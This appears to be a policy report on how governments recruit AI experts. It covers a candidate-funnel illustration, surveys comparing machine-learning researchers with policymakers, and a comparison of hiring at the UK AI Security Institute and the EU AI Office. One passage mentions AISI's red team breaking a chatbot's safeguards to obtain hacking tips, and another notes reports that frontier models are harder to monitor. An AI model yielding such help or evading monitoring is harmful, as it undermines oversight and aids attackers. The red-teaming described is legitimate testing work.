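Pay is only one of the conditions a candidate has to accept. The table below is an illustration, not an estimate. It starts with 1,000 people in the US who can run a serious evaluation and removes those who fail each condition in turn. The first percentage is the share of US residents among new PhDs in AI software subjects, which slightly overstates the share of citizens because it includes permanent residents. The other percentages are invented.

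| Condition | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Has the skills | | 1,000 |
| Is a citizen | 45% | 450 |
| Can get a security clearance | 80% | 360 |
| Would move to the capital | 40% | 144 |
| Would accept the pay | 25% | 36 |

None of the conditions is very unusual, but together they exclude more than 96% of the people who could do the job. An agency that saw only the last row might well conclude that the country had trained too few experts.

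Training another 1,000 people would double the final number to 72. A pay rise that persuaded half of the candidates to accept instead of a quarter would have the same effect, as would remote work that made the location acceptable to 80%. Removing the citizenship rule would raise the number to 80. An agency could make some of these changes to pay, location and eligibility within a year, while training a new cohort of experts takes much longer. The changes also have drawbacks, and a security service may have good reasons to insist on citizenship.

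The calculation assumes that the conditions are independent, but they rarely are. Someone willing to take a large pay cut for public service may also be more willing to move. If everyone who would accept the pay would also move to the capital, 90 people would remain instead of 36. Other links between conditions shrink the pool. AISI can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles, but the UK's lower levels of security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence, and the highest usually requires ten. A foreign engineer who meets the nationality rules may therefore still be unable to take a post that needs clearance, so opening a job to foreigners can add fewer candidates than calculated.

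### What employers say

The table leaves out people who accept all the terms and then give up waiting. This was the main complaint at an August 2024 discussion of US federal hiring, which CSET hosted as part of a series with two other Georgetown bodies, the Beeck Center and the Tech Institute. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarises the discussion. One participant argued that the problem was slow hiring and onboarding, not attracting AI talent. Many talented technologists were eager to work for the government, the participant said, but the process took so long that many of them dropped out. Many others at the meeting agreed that this was the crucial problem.

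Some participants thought that agencies also wasted the people they hired. New staff arrived to "do AI" without a clear project and ended up in general IT work. To compete on salary, agencies sometimes hired technical people near the top of the pay scale, which left them little room for promotion. One participant estimated that 20% of the AI talent already in government went unidentified. The estimate cannot be checked, but if it is roughly right, some agencies could find a technical adviser by asking their own staff.

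This is weak evidence. The meeting was by invitation, and Hague and colleagues do not name the participants or say how many there were. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the series. People who spend a day discussing how to improve government hiring are likely to think that better hiring is the answer, and people who observe recruitment see the candidates who drop out but not those who never applied because of the salary. Most of the discussion was also about hiring people to build and use AI inside agencies, who need different experience from people who question OpenAI about a test report. Even so, an agency could use its own recruitment records to check the participants' claim that good candidates exist but drop out.

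In a small set of semi-structured interviews, people who hire for AI governance at research organisations, policy think tanks and AI companies all wanted staff who could develop concrete policy proposals. They had trouble finding people who could both judge whether a policy was a good idea overall and work out exactly what an official would have to do to carry it out. Two other interviewees, asked about technical work, said that researchers who could handle badly defined questions were especially hard to find.

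Their example was the question of how good decentralised AI training, spread across many sites instead of one large data centre, will get. A hardware engineer could estimate the speed of the connections between sites, and a machine-learning researcher could estimate how much slower training would be. But somebody first has to decide what "good" means. For a regulator, it might mean good enough for a company to split up a training run so that no single data centre attracts attention. Once an agency has defined the term, it can contract out the two estimates fairly easily, but it is much harder to contract out the task of defining it.

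There were only a handful of interviews, and the exact number is not available. The employers had an interest in drawing more applicants into their field, and several came from a small community that is especially worried about the risks of advanced AI. None was hiring for a government. They also valued skills that have little to do with machine learning: clear writing, a good knowledge of how institutions work in practice, and the ability to learn a new subject quickly. For most policy roles, they did not require a technical degree if the candidate was comfortable learning about the technology. A government that advertises only for machine-learning PhDs may therefore miss some of the people these employers find hardest to hire.

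## Surveys of how machine-learning researchers and policy professionals differ

Many people in AI governance believe that employers may struggle to find people who understand both AI and policy because the two fields teach people to think differently. They think machine-learning researchers and policy professionals use the same words for different things, trust different kinds of evidence and work to different deadlines, so a government could hire excellent engineers and still make poor use of them.

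Differences between machine-learning researchers and policy professionals are difficult to measure because few surveys ask both groups the same questions, and officials seldom take part. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the views of 272 experts, only 12 of whom said they worked for a government. Policymakers and regulators made up 6% of the sample in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026). Most studies instead compare researchers with a substitute for officials, such as policy documents, think-tank staff or the general public.

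### Definitions of AI

In the best-known comparison, *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) compared survey responses from two samples of AI researchers (98 and 86 people) with 40 policy and ethics documents from 2017 to 2019. They used a scheme from a standard textbook to separate definitions of AI that compare machines with people, such as the imitation of human intelligence, from those that describe what a system does, such as pursuing a goal or drawing correct conclusions.

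When the 86 researchers chose among four sample definitions, 65% preferred one that described function. In the documents, 57% of the definitions compared AI with people. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

The choice of definition can decide which systems a rule covers. Among the 98 researchers, 80% agreed that automatic licence-plate readers are AI, and 74% said the same of software that matches faces to police booking photographs. City employees in an earlier study did not count either as AI. If a council orders a review of every AI system its police use, and the official compiling the list thinks of AI as something that resembles a person, the list will omit the plate readers.

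The gap is modest, though. On these figures, two researchers picked at random would favour the same type of definition about 55% of the time, and a random researcher's preferred type would match a random document's about 48% of the time. The documents are also an imperfect guide to what officials think, because companies and campaign groups wrote some of them. The gap has probably narrowed since 2019. Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's definition, which describes a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, and the EU AI Act later used very similar wording.

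### Where the groups agree

Researchers and elected officials give broadly similar answers when asked whether AI needs more oversight. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 68% wanted AI safety to have higher priority (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). In mid-2023, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 504 elected county, city and township officials, and 72% supported rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair (*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, 2025). The officials' overall support for government regulation had risen from 56% to 74% in a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT.

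State legislators had similar views even before ChatGPT. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed 129 of them in late 2021 and early 2022 in *How New Issues Become Polarized*. Of these legislators, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% thought its social and ethical risks were a major concern. Only about 2% of those invited took part, so the sample may lean towards people with an interest in AI. The surveys also asked different questions in different years, but they give little support to the idea that scientists worry about AI while politicians ignore it.

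Many politicians also admit that they know too little. Of the local officials, 52% said they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they would. In a YouGov poll of British MPs, reported in Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), only 23% felt that they understood what AI meant for citizens and society. Only 6% of the 108 MPs thought existing regulators had the skills to handle AI, according to UK Tech News' *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* (2023). These polls are old and measure confidence rather than knowledge, but they suggest that politicians will often be willing to listen to an engineer who offers to explain something.

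Researchers and the public differ more in their trust in institutions. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the US rated their trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73, while the American public rated theirs at 1.56. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did (1.74 compared with 1.06). Asked what they would do if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% of researchers said they would resign or threaten to. Attitudes may have changed since 2019, but higher pay and plainer language may not solve a defence ministry's trouble recruiting engineers.

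### Evidence, uncertainty and deadlines

A machine-learning researcher may change their mind because of a benchmark score (a model's result on a standard set of tasks) or a preprint (a paper posted online before peer review). A journal paper could come out after people have stopped using the model it describes. An official can find the same preprint persuasive but be unable to act on it. An order against a company has to survive in court, so the official needs a record of who ran the test, on which version of the model, and how the company replied.

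A machine-learning researcher may see consultation responses as a pile of opinions, but officials use them to learn who would bear the costs of a rule. In the US, an agency that ignores significant comments also risks losing in court. Neither profession has the higher standard of evidence overall, since a preprint is poor proof that an agency treated people fairly and a consultation is a poor way to measure what a model can do.

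Some policy questions don't suit benchmarks. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that a benchmark needs correct answers, while diplomats often disagree about the right answer even years later. Governments may want security, legitimacy and economic advantage at once, so deciding what counts as success is partly political. Pozniak and Sania suggest breaking the work into smaller tasks that evaluators can test, and leaving people to combine the results.

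Legislators respond to stories as well as data. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff sent about 7,300 US state legislators randomly chosen versions of an email (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some versions told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial-recognition error. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet, and a control version only described the organisation that sent it. The stories raised engagement by 30% over the control, and the factual versions did about as well. Engagement meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, so the experiment does not show what would change a vote. But a technical adviser who presents only numbers may be missing an easy way to get legislators' attention.

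The groups also express uncertainty differently. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts with ranges from 339 experts. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, and gave a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. Local officials in the survey by Hatz and colleagues could choose "don't know", and about a quarter did so when asked about AI's effect on international conflict. Some of this difference comes from how the questions were asked. But legislators have to vote yes or no, and a range helps them only if someone explains which part of it would change the decision. For example, an adviser could say that a retraining scheme designed for 9% of working hours has a 75% chance of being too small.

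One LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Murphy and colleagues report the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities, because a forecaster could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and therefore that most of it won't. Even a careful official could repeat this error in good faith by quoting the 23% in a briefing. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the wording of a similar question.

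The difference in deadlines between researchers and policy professionals is probably the hardest to remove. Jacobson and colleagues finished their survey in early 2022, and their article came out in January 2026. Hatz and colleagues published their 2023 results in January 2025. An adviser whose committee votes this week can't wait for such studies, and opinion may have changed by the time they appear. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), LEAP's experts raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. Advisers therefore have to judge which earlier findings still hold, a skill that research training does not particularly reward.

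### "Safety", "model" and "risk"

Researchers can leave a word vague when their readers will know what they mean, but in a law, the meaning of the same word determines who has legal duties.

"Safety" can mean that a chatbot refuses to help build a weapon, that a model pursues the goals its developers intended, or that a car does not hit anyone. In its 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the White House promised people protection from "unsafe or ineffective systems". Reuel and colleagues object that there is no robust way to establish comprehensively whether a model is harmless. A lawyer might reply that product law seldom requires such proof, and that "safe" usually means an acceptable level of risk after sensible precautions. Idaho's legislators faced a similar problem in 2019 with a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. An early version required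 proof that the software was free of bias. After arguing about whether bias was a real problem and whether anyone could prove its absence, they settled for opening the documents behind these tools to public inspection.

The word "model" is just as ambiguous. If a bank trains an existing model further on its own documents, an engineer may call the result a new model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the bank normally takes on a provider's legal duties only if the extra training used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Few banks would use that much, so a bank is usually not legally the provider of a new model, even if its engineers call the model new.

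The AI Act defines "risk" much as an engineer would, as the probability of harm combined with its severity. But it classifies systems as "high-risk" mainly by whether they fall on a list of products and uses, including hiring and education. A hiring tool that almost never makes a mistake can therefore still be high-risk in law, and a dangerous system may not be if it falls outside the list.

A good glossary would prevent many of these confusions, but it would not help where the law requires something that nobody can do yet. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised protocols, although many risks had no test when Reuel and colleagues wrote. The Act also requires the data behind high-risk systems to have "appropriate statistical properties" with regard to possible bias, but there is no generally accepted way to turn fairness into a technical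 requirement.

### How much evidence should come before regulation

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn against demanding too much evidence before governments act. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for decades. AI companies also control much of the relevant evidence, and some harms are easier to measure than others, so the published record may be biased towards risks that are familiar or easy to test. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and give outside assessors access.

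In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), published in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues put more weight on getting rules right. They want policy to draw on credible evidence and to speed up its production by encouraging tests before release, making companies disclose more about their safety practices and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws. They care about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do without it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that researchers already agree to some extent on this idea in the case of openly released models, though they disagree about how large the marginal risk is.

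Both papers support early rules on disclosure and outside scrutiny. They differ more on how strong the evidence should be before a government imposes something costlier, such as a limit on releasing a model. Suppose, for example, that a rule would cost €10 million a year and have a 20% chance of preventing €100 million of harm a year, and that a one-year study would settle whether the harm is real.

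| Policy | Expected net benefit in year 1 | In each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule permanently | €10 million | €10 million |
| Wait for the study, then decide | €0 | €18 million |
| Adopt the rule, then repeal it if the study finds no harm | €10 million | €18 million |

In this example, acting early is best if governments can repeal bad rules. If rules tend to stay in force whatever the evidence, waiting becomes better than a permanent rule during the third year. But waiting produces nothing if the study needs data that companies will not release without a rule, the situation Casper and colleagues fear. Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed rules can burden research and favour large companies, which might push the yearly cost well above €10 million.

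Most people on both sides of this argument are computer scientists. The legislators Jacobson and colleagues surveyed mostly wanted to start regulating immediately and were, if anything, more willing to act on incomplete evidence than many researchers. So the dispute does not divide neatly between researchers and officials.

### What each profession rewards

Research careers depend largely on publishing something new, and engineers at AI companies get credit for products that people use. Policy work rewards building coalitions, being ready when a decision comes up, and discretion. A regulator may find it very useful to run an existing test on a new model, but few conferences would accept a paper about it.

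Confidentiality is a source of friction between machine-learning researchers and governments. Zhang and colleagues found that 84% of the researchers they surveyed thought authors must always share a high-level description of their methods. Pozniak and Sania observe that governments have strategic reasons to hide even which tasks they use AI for and how they test it. The conflict is only partial, since 59% of the same researchers supported reviewing potentially harmful work before publication, and only 22% thought authors must always share the trained model.

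An engineer who joins a government institute might spend six months on a serious flaw in an unreleased model. The developer fixes it before release, and the contract forbids everyone from discussing it. This may be the most useful work of the engineer's career, but a university hiring committee will see six months without a paper. A policy adviser who persuades a legislative committee to change one sentence of a bill has a similar problem, because the bill doesn't say who wrote the sentence.

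This would probably deter mid-career researchers more than new graduates, who have less to lose, or senior professors, who have secure jobs. It might also make returning to research harder than leaving. Both points are inferences from the incentives, because there is little systematic data on what happens to researchers who move into policy. An agency can weaken the deterrent by letting technical staff publish some of their work under their own names and giving them time to do so.

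### Is culture really the obstacle?

Policy professionals and the people who build AI mostly make similar forecasts about it, which suggests that professional culture does not strongly shape their beliefs. Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy professionals. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. Its sample included 27 people from AI companies and 25 from AI policy organisations. The middle half of these AI experts gave probabilities ranging from 16.5% to 60% for slow AI progress by 2030.

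Karger and colleagues also found that disagreement about the long-run economy came mostly from different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less from different beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Hiring more machine-learning engineers would do little to settle questions about AI's economic effects.

These panels probably understate the gap inside a typical ministry. Their policy members came largely from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations and already worked on AI. In the study by Karger and colleagues, they also spent about eight hours on the questions. An official who moved from transport policy to AI last month might answer very differently.

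Surveys about values find larger gaps than surveys about forecasts, but they compare researchers with the public. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked both groups whether governments should already be regulating AI that could have subjective experiences. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. On a comparable question, a 2025 Pew survey found that 56% of experts and 17% of the public were optimistic. Political parties can differ even more, as in a poll of 40 state legislators in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026).

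| Survey | Question | Gap between researchers and the public | Spread within researchers or legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | How important is it to manage US–China competition over AI? (0 to 3) | 0.75 | 0.67 between researchers with first degrees from China and from Europe |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | Should governments regulate now? (−2 to 2) | 0.90 | Standard deviation of 1.35 among researchers |
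| *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* | Will AI's long-term impact be good? | 23 points | 23 points between its practitioners and Pew's experts |
| Jacobson and colleagues | Should government build more AI expertise? | Not asked | 31 points between Democratic and Republican legislators |
| Axios | Should the federal government regulate AI? | Not asked | 45 points between Democratic and Republican legislators |

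The gap between the public and researchers on regulating AI that has experiences is one of the larger ones, but their answers still overlap a lot. If the answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen member of the public would favor regulation more strongly than a randomly chosen researcher about 69% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. On AI's long-term impact, groups of experts differed from each other as much as experts differed from non-experts.

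The party gaps also suggest that some supposed misunderstandings are conflicts over interests or values. A legislator who votes against hiring AI experts may understand exactly what the experts would do but want smaller government. Republican legislators ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did as voices to listen to on AI policy, and clearer definitions would not change that. A company that argues for a narrow legal meaning of "model" may understand the regulator's meaning but want fewer duties. One way to distinguish a misunderstanding from a conflict is to ask each side to describe the other's position until the other accepts the description. If they still disagree, better communication probably won't end the dispute.

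Cultural differences, especially over deadlines and standards of proof, may still slow people down. But the surveys do not support treating these differences as the main obstacle, and there are signs that policymakers would listen to researchers. Legislators from both parties, on average, ranked academics second among seven groups to consult on AI's ethical and social effects.

It is less clear whether joint training or mixed teams would narrow the remaining gap. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed 29 European experts from different fields about AI governance in two rounds, but it was designed to reveal disagreements, and only 21 or 22 people answered the final questions. The survey on disinformation covered AI developers, journalists, security specialists and some policymakers. They broadly agreed on which remedies could work, contrary to the study's initial expectation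 that experts would split into camps, but differed over which should come first. Neither study measured the same people before and after they had worked together.

A trial could do this fairly cheaply. Schiff and Schiff have shown that researchers can randomly assign thousands of legislators to receive different emails. A government could randomly assign some of a few hundred officials to mixed teams for several months, then ask all of them to find the gaps in a developer's test report. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for joint training and for fellowships to bridge the professions rests mostly on plausibility.

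## Two recruiters compared: the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

AISI and the EU AI Office have spent several years recruiting similar people under very different rules, which allows a comparison of hiring rules that nobody has tested in a controlled trial. AISI opened in November 2023 and the AI Office in June 2024. Both need people who can test frontier models. Friederike Grosse-Holz left AISI for the AI Office's safety unit, and at least two people went the opposite way in 2025, according to Transformer. The two therefore recruit from overlapping pools of people, although AISI can hire from much more of the world.

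The figures below come from different dates, so small differences between them mean little.

| | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 250 (August 2025) | More than 140 (mid-2026) |
| Technical staff | About 90 (August 2025), later more than 100 | Probably most of a safety unit of about 40 (mid-2026), plus some in other units |
| Budget | £100m ($135m) at the start; more recently £66m a year | €46.5m ($55m) (reported in autumn 2025) |
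| Top advertised pay | £145,000, or about $196,000 (September 2026) | About $120,000, lightly taxed (autumn 2025) |
| Nationality | Almost any for technical jobs; stricter for others (November 2026) | EU citizens only (July 2026) |
| Main location | London | Brussels |
| Legal power over developers | None | Since August 2026: can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines |

### What the headcounts cover

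Published staff numbers for both bodies appear to contradict each other. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report published in The Star, put AISI at roughly 100 employees. Nine months earlier, AISI had given its size as about 250. If both figures covered the same group, AISI would have lost 60% of its staff, yet it advertised research jobs from junior to principal level that summer.

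The newspaper's figure is much more likely to cover only technical staff. The AI Security Institute's *About* page mentions more than 100 technical staff and lists the policy, operations and strategy teams separately. Some of the 250 may also be secondees or consultants, whom a reporter asking about employees would not count.

The AI Office's staff numbers are harder to interpret because some cover the whole office and others only its safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament before enforcement began that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit. Most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In late July 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan,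 2026) put the unit at 36 people. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the New York Times put it at about 40 in September. Departures or a different way of counting secondees could explain this small difference, which hardly affects the comparison with AISI.

A bigger mistake is to treat the safety unit as the whole enforcement team. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), an article on a Czech website, describes 36 officials as the control team for all of Europe. Politis reported that the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together had 71 people, so the article leaves out about half of the enforcement staff in Brussels and everyone in the national authorities.

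On 31 July 2026, McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. That month the Commission had also invited applications for about 40 posts that would open during 2027. These are probably the same posts, since the numbers are so close, but neither source confirms it. If they are, the new team did not yet exist when enforcement began, and the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027, provided every post is filled and nobody leaves.

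AISI has roughly two and a half times as many people who could test a model as the EU AI Office's safety unit, based on AISI's 100 or so technical staff and a safety unit of about 40. Comparisons using AISI's total of 250 staff are less fair, because that total includes policy and operations staff. It is about seven times the safety unit's 36 but less than twice the AI Office's total of 140, and much of the AI Office works on robotics, innovation and other matters far from enforcement.

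### How AISI hires

British civil servants have fixed pay grades, so AISI raises the pay of technical staff by adding a "technical allowance" to the base salary for their grade. Staff can spend the allowance as they like. AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, an advertisement for researchers who attack AI models to find their weaknesses, gives the full scale. Total pay ranges from £65,000 (a base of £39,850 and an allowance of £25,150) to £145,000 (a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395). The two highest levels have the same base salary and differ only in the allowance.

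The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of pay, depending on the level. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary to staff pensions but nothing on the allowance, so someone on £145,000 receives a pension contribution of about £21,600 a year, instead of the £42,000 they would receive if the allowance counted.

AISI's salary range is well above the AI Office's before tax, but most of the gap disappears after tax. At 2025–26 rates, someone in England earning £145,000 keeps about £89,000 (about $120,000) after income tax and national insurance, before their own pension contributions. This is the same as the top of the AI Office's lightly taxed range. At the bottom of AISI's range, a £65,000 salary leaves about $65,000 after tax, compared with $55,000 at the AI Office. The comparison is rough because the postings may describe different levels of seniority, but it suggests that higher pay is not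 the main reason AISI grew faster.

Flexibility in setting pay may matter more than the minimum and maximum salaries. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, told Transformer that the Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room to attract people from companies. A young engineer with rare skills could start fairly high on AISI's scale, while fixed grades tend to reward qualifications and years of service.

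AISI also benefits from being able to hire foreign engineers and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, an American who led its red team at 25, chose AISI over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. The AI Office could not have considered him unless he also had an EU passport. AISI's non-technical staff, however, have to meet the normal civil service requirements, such as Commonwealth citizenship or settled status.

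AISI says it designed itself "like a startup in the government". In practice, much of this is ordinary good recruitment. Technical applicants send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a coding exercise, and have two to four interviews. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that AISI has also piloted "Class Approvals", which let it hire specialists faster while keeping standards for interviews and oversight.

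AISI also hired well-known people early. In *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that AISI used experience at frontier AI companies as one of its performance indicators. Less than three months after it was founded, its staff had more than 50 years of such experience between them. Ten people with five years each would reach that total, so the team need not have been large. But Petropoulos and Reddel argue that scientists are reluctant to join an office without a well-qualified scientific leader, which would make the first few appointments unusually valuable.

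Some staff described their time at AISI to the New York Times as a "tour of duty", and many had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. People who own shares in those companies can give up even more. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026. A $100,000 stake would have grown to more than $20 million over that period, before accounting for new shares issued by the company. Few governments can count on finding many people willing to give up that much money.

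### What AISI's rules leave unsolved

Every recruit needs a basic security check, and AISI strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check, which recent arrivals in the UK usually cannot get. Wallich said that long and restrictive clearance procedures can stop experts from sharing technical knowledge in classified settings. Because AISI works on cyberattacks and biological weapons, classified settings are among those where that knowledge would be most useful.

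Wallich also criticised rigid promotion structures, standardised interview panels and the practice of hiding candidates' names from assessors. Governments adopted the last two for good reasons, but both can make it harder to recognise unusual technical talent. In a small research field, an assessor who cannot see a candidate's name may be unable to look up the work that would justify hiring them.

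AISI's senior team has changed a lot. AISI now lists Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Adam Beaumont was in charge as interim director in May. By the end of November there were two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). These changes are little evidence of retention among less senior staff, for which there are no published rates.

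If people join AISI for a tour of duty, turnover is intended. If AISI had 100 technical staff who stayed for two years on average, it would have to replace 50 of them every year to stay the same size. If they stayed for four years, it would have to replace 25. Good recruitment can keep staff numbers steady for a long time despite poor retention, but they would fall quickly during a hiring freeze.

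Hiring better staff also cannot give AISI legal powers, although it may help the institute get voluntary access to models. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the US to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model. AISI's red team broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. The team reports such flaws to the developer and relies on the developer to fix them.

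AISI's access to information beyond the finished model is less clear. It advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how companies train and create the top models. Both could be accurate if companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details.

### How the AI Office hires

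The European Commission's July 2026 call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), sets out several steps for applicants. They first register in the EU's central recruitment database and then fill in a separate form for the AI Office, which for this call was due by 8 September 2026. Each time a post opens, officials search the forms and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Candidates must pass the test before the Commission can recruit them, but passing does not entitle them to a job.

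Because the posts open throughout 2027, someone who applied at the deadline could wait about four to fifteen months for a place. An AI company could easily make an offer in that time. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, told Transformer that some candidates had taken other jobs while their applications were going through. Uuk wants stricter enforcement and a larger office, but people made the same complaint about US federal hiring.

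Successful applicants get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. Even if nobody left early, an office that filled 40 posts this way would have to replace about seven people a year on average, unless it found them another type of EU post. Unlike AISI, whose staff leave by choice, the AI Office would eventually have to let go of some people who wanted to stay. Moving to Brussels for a single guaranteed year is also a lot to ask of someone with a secure job in another country.

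Applicants must be EU citizens and know a second EU language well enough to do the job. According to Baneth, there is probably no formal quota for each of the 27 nationalities, but there is an implicit political wish for a balance among them. A manager who has found two excellent Dutch engineers may therefore come under pressure to keep looking. Transformer reported that this pressure had slowed hiring further.

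The Commission defines the technical jobs broadly. It wants people who can train large models, protect model weights from theft, run evaluations, audit companies or study AI's effects on society, and it sets no minimum years of experience for technology specialists. It also wants to fill some of the 40 posts with lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, but does not say how many of each. If half the posts were technical, the two enforcement units would gain 20 technologists.

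Even those posts are uncertain, because they depend on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. AISI's funding looks more secure. The institute refers to long-term commitments, and in October 2026 HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for it.

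The AI Office has still attracted some strong candidates. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists for the office in two rounds of hiring in 2024. Jan Brauner, a researcher who had worked at Oxford and the American research organisation RAND, was the first member of the safety unit, and Simon Möller came from Google. The clearest failures were in filling senior posts. In autumn 2025, more than a year after the office opened, it had no head of the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser.

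### The scientific adviser and the panel

Applications for the adviser's job closed in December 2024. Petropoulos and Reddel, of the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, had urged the Commission to look outside its own staff, arguing that the EU institutions were very unlikely to already employ a suitable AI scientist. The Commission eventually chose an outsider, the Oxford professor Alessandro Abate. It mentioned his appointment in its statement on the start of enforcement in August 2026, 20 months after the application deadline.

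This delay is much longer than the several months ordinary recruitment takes, and low pay alone does not explain it well. A professor would not usually give up an AI company's salary to take the job, which also carries considerable prestige. Eligibility rules, disagreement within the Commission or a weak first set of applicants could each have caused the delay.

The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office expertise without the need to recruit through the EU's staff grades. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Their expertise includes frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, and they advise on which models pose systemic risks and how to evaluate them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

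The panel's 60 experts outnumber the safety unit's 40 staff, but they have other jobs. If each gave the panel two days a month, they would provide 1,440 days a year, about the work of six or seven full-time staff. Some of that time would go to national market surveillance authorities, which can also ask for the panel's help, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). A panel like this can tell the AI Office that a test is badly designed, but it can't spend six weeks running a better one.

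### More work since August 2026

The AI Office's new powers have increased its need for staff. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, and it needs staff with the technical knowledge to judge the answer.

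The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. It therefore supervises OpenAI's own chatbot, while a German authority would normally supervise a hiring tool that a small German company builds on OpenAI's model. When the Commission proposed centralising enforcement this way in November 2025, it planned to hire 53 more people, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*.

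The office has also opened channels for complaints from the public, reports from whistleblowers at AI companies, and warnings from businesses that build on other companies' models. It cannot control how many it receives. A complaint that a chatbot failed to identify itself as a machine may take an hour to check, but a whistleblower's claim that a company falsified test results could occupy several engineers for months.

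### How many people would be enough?

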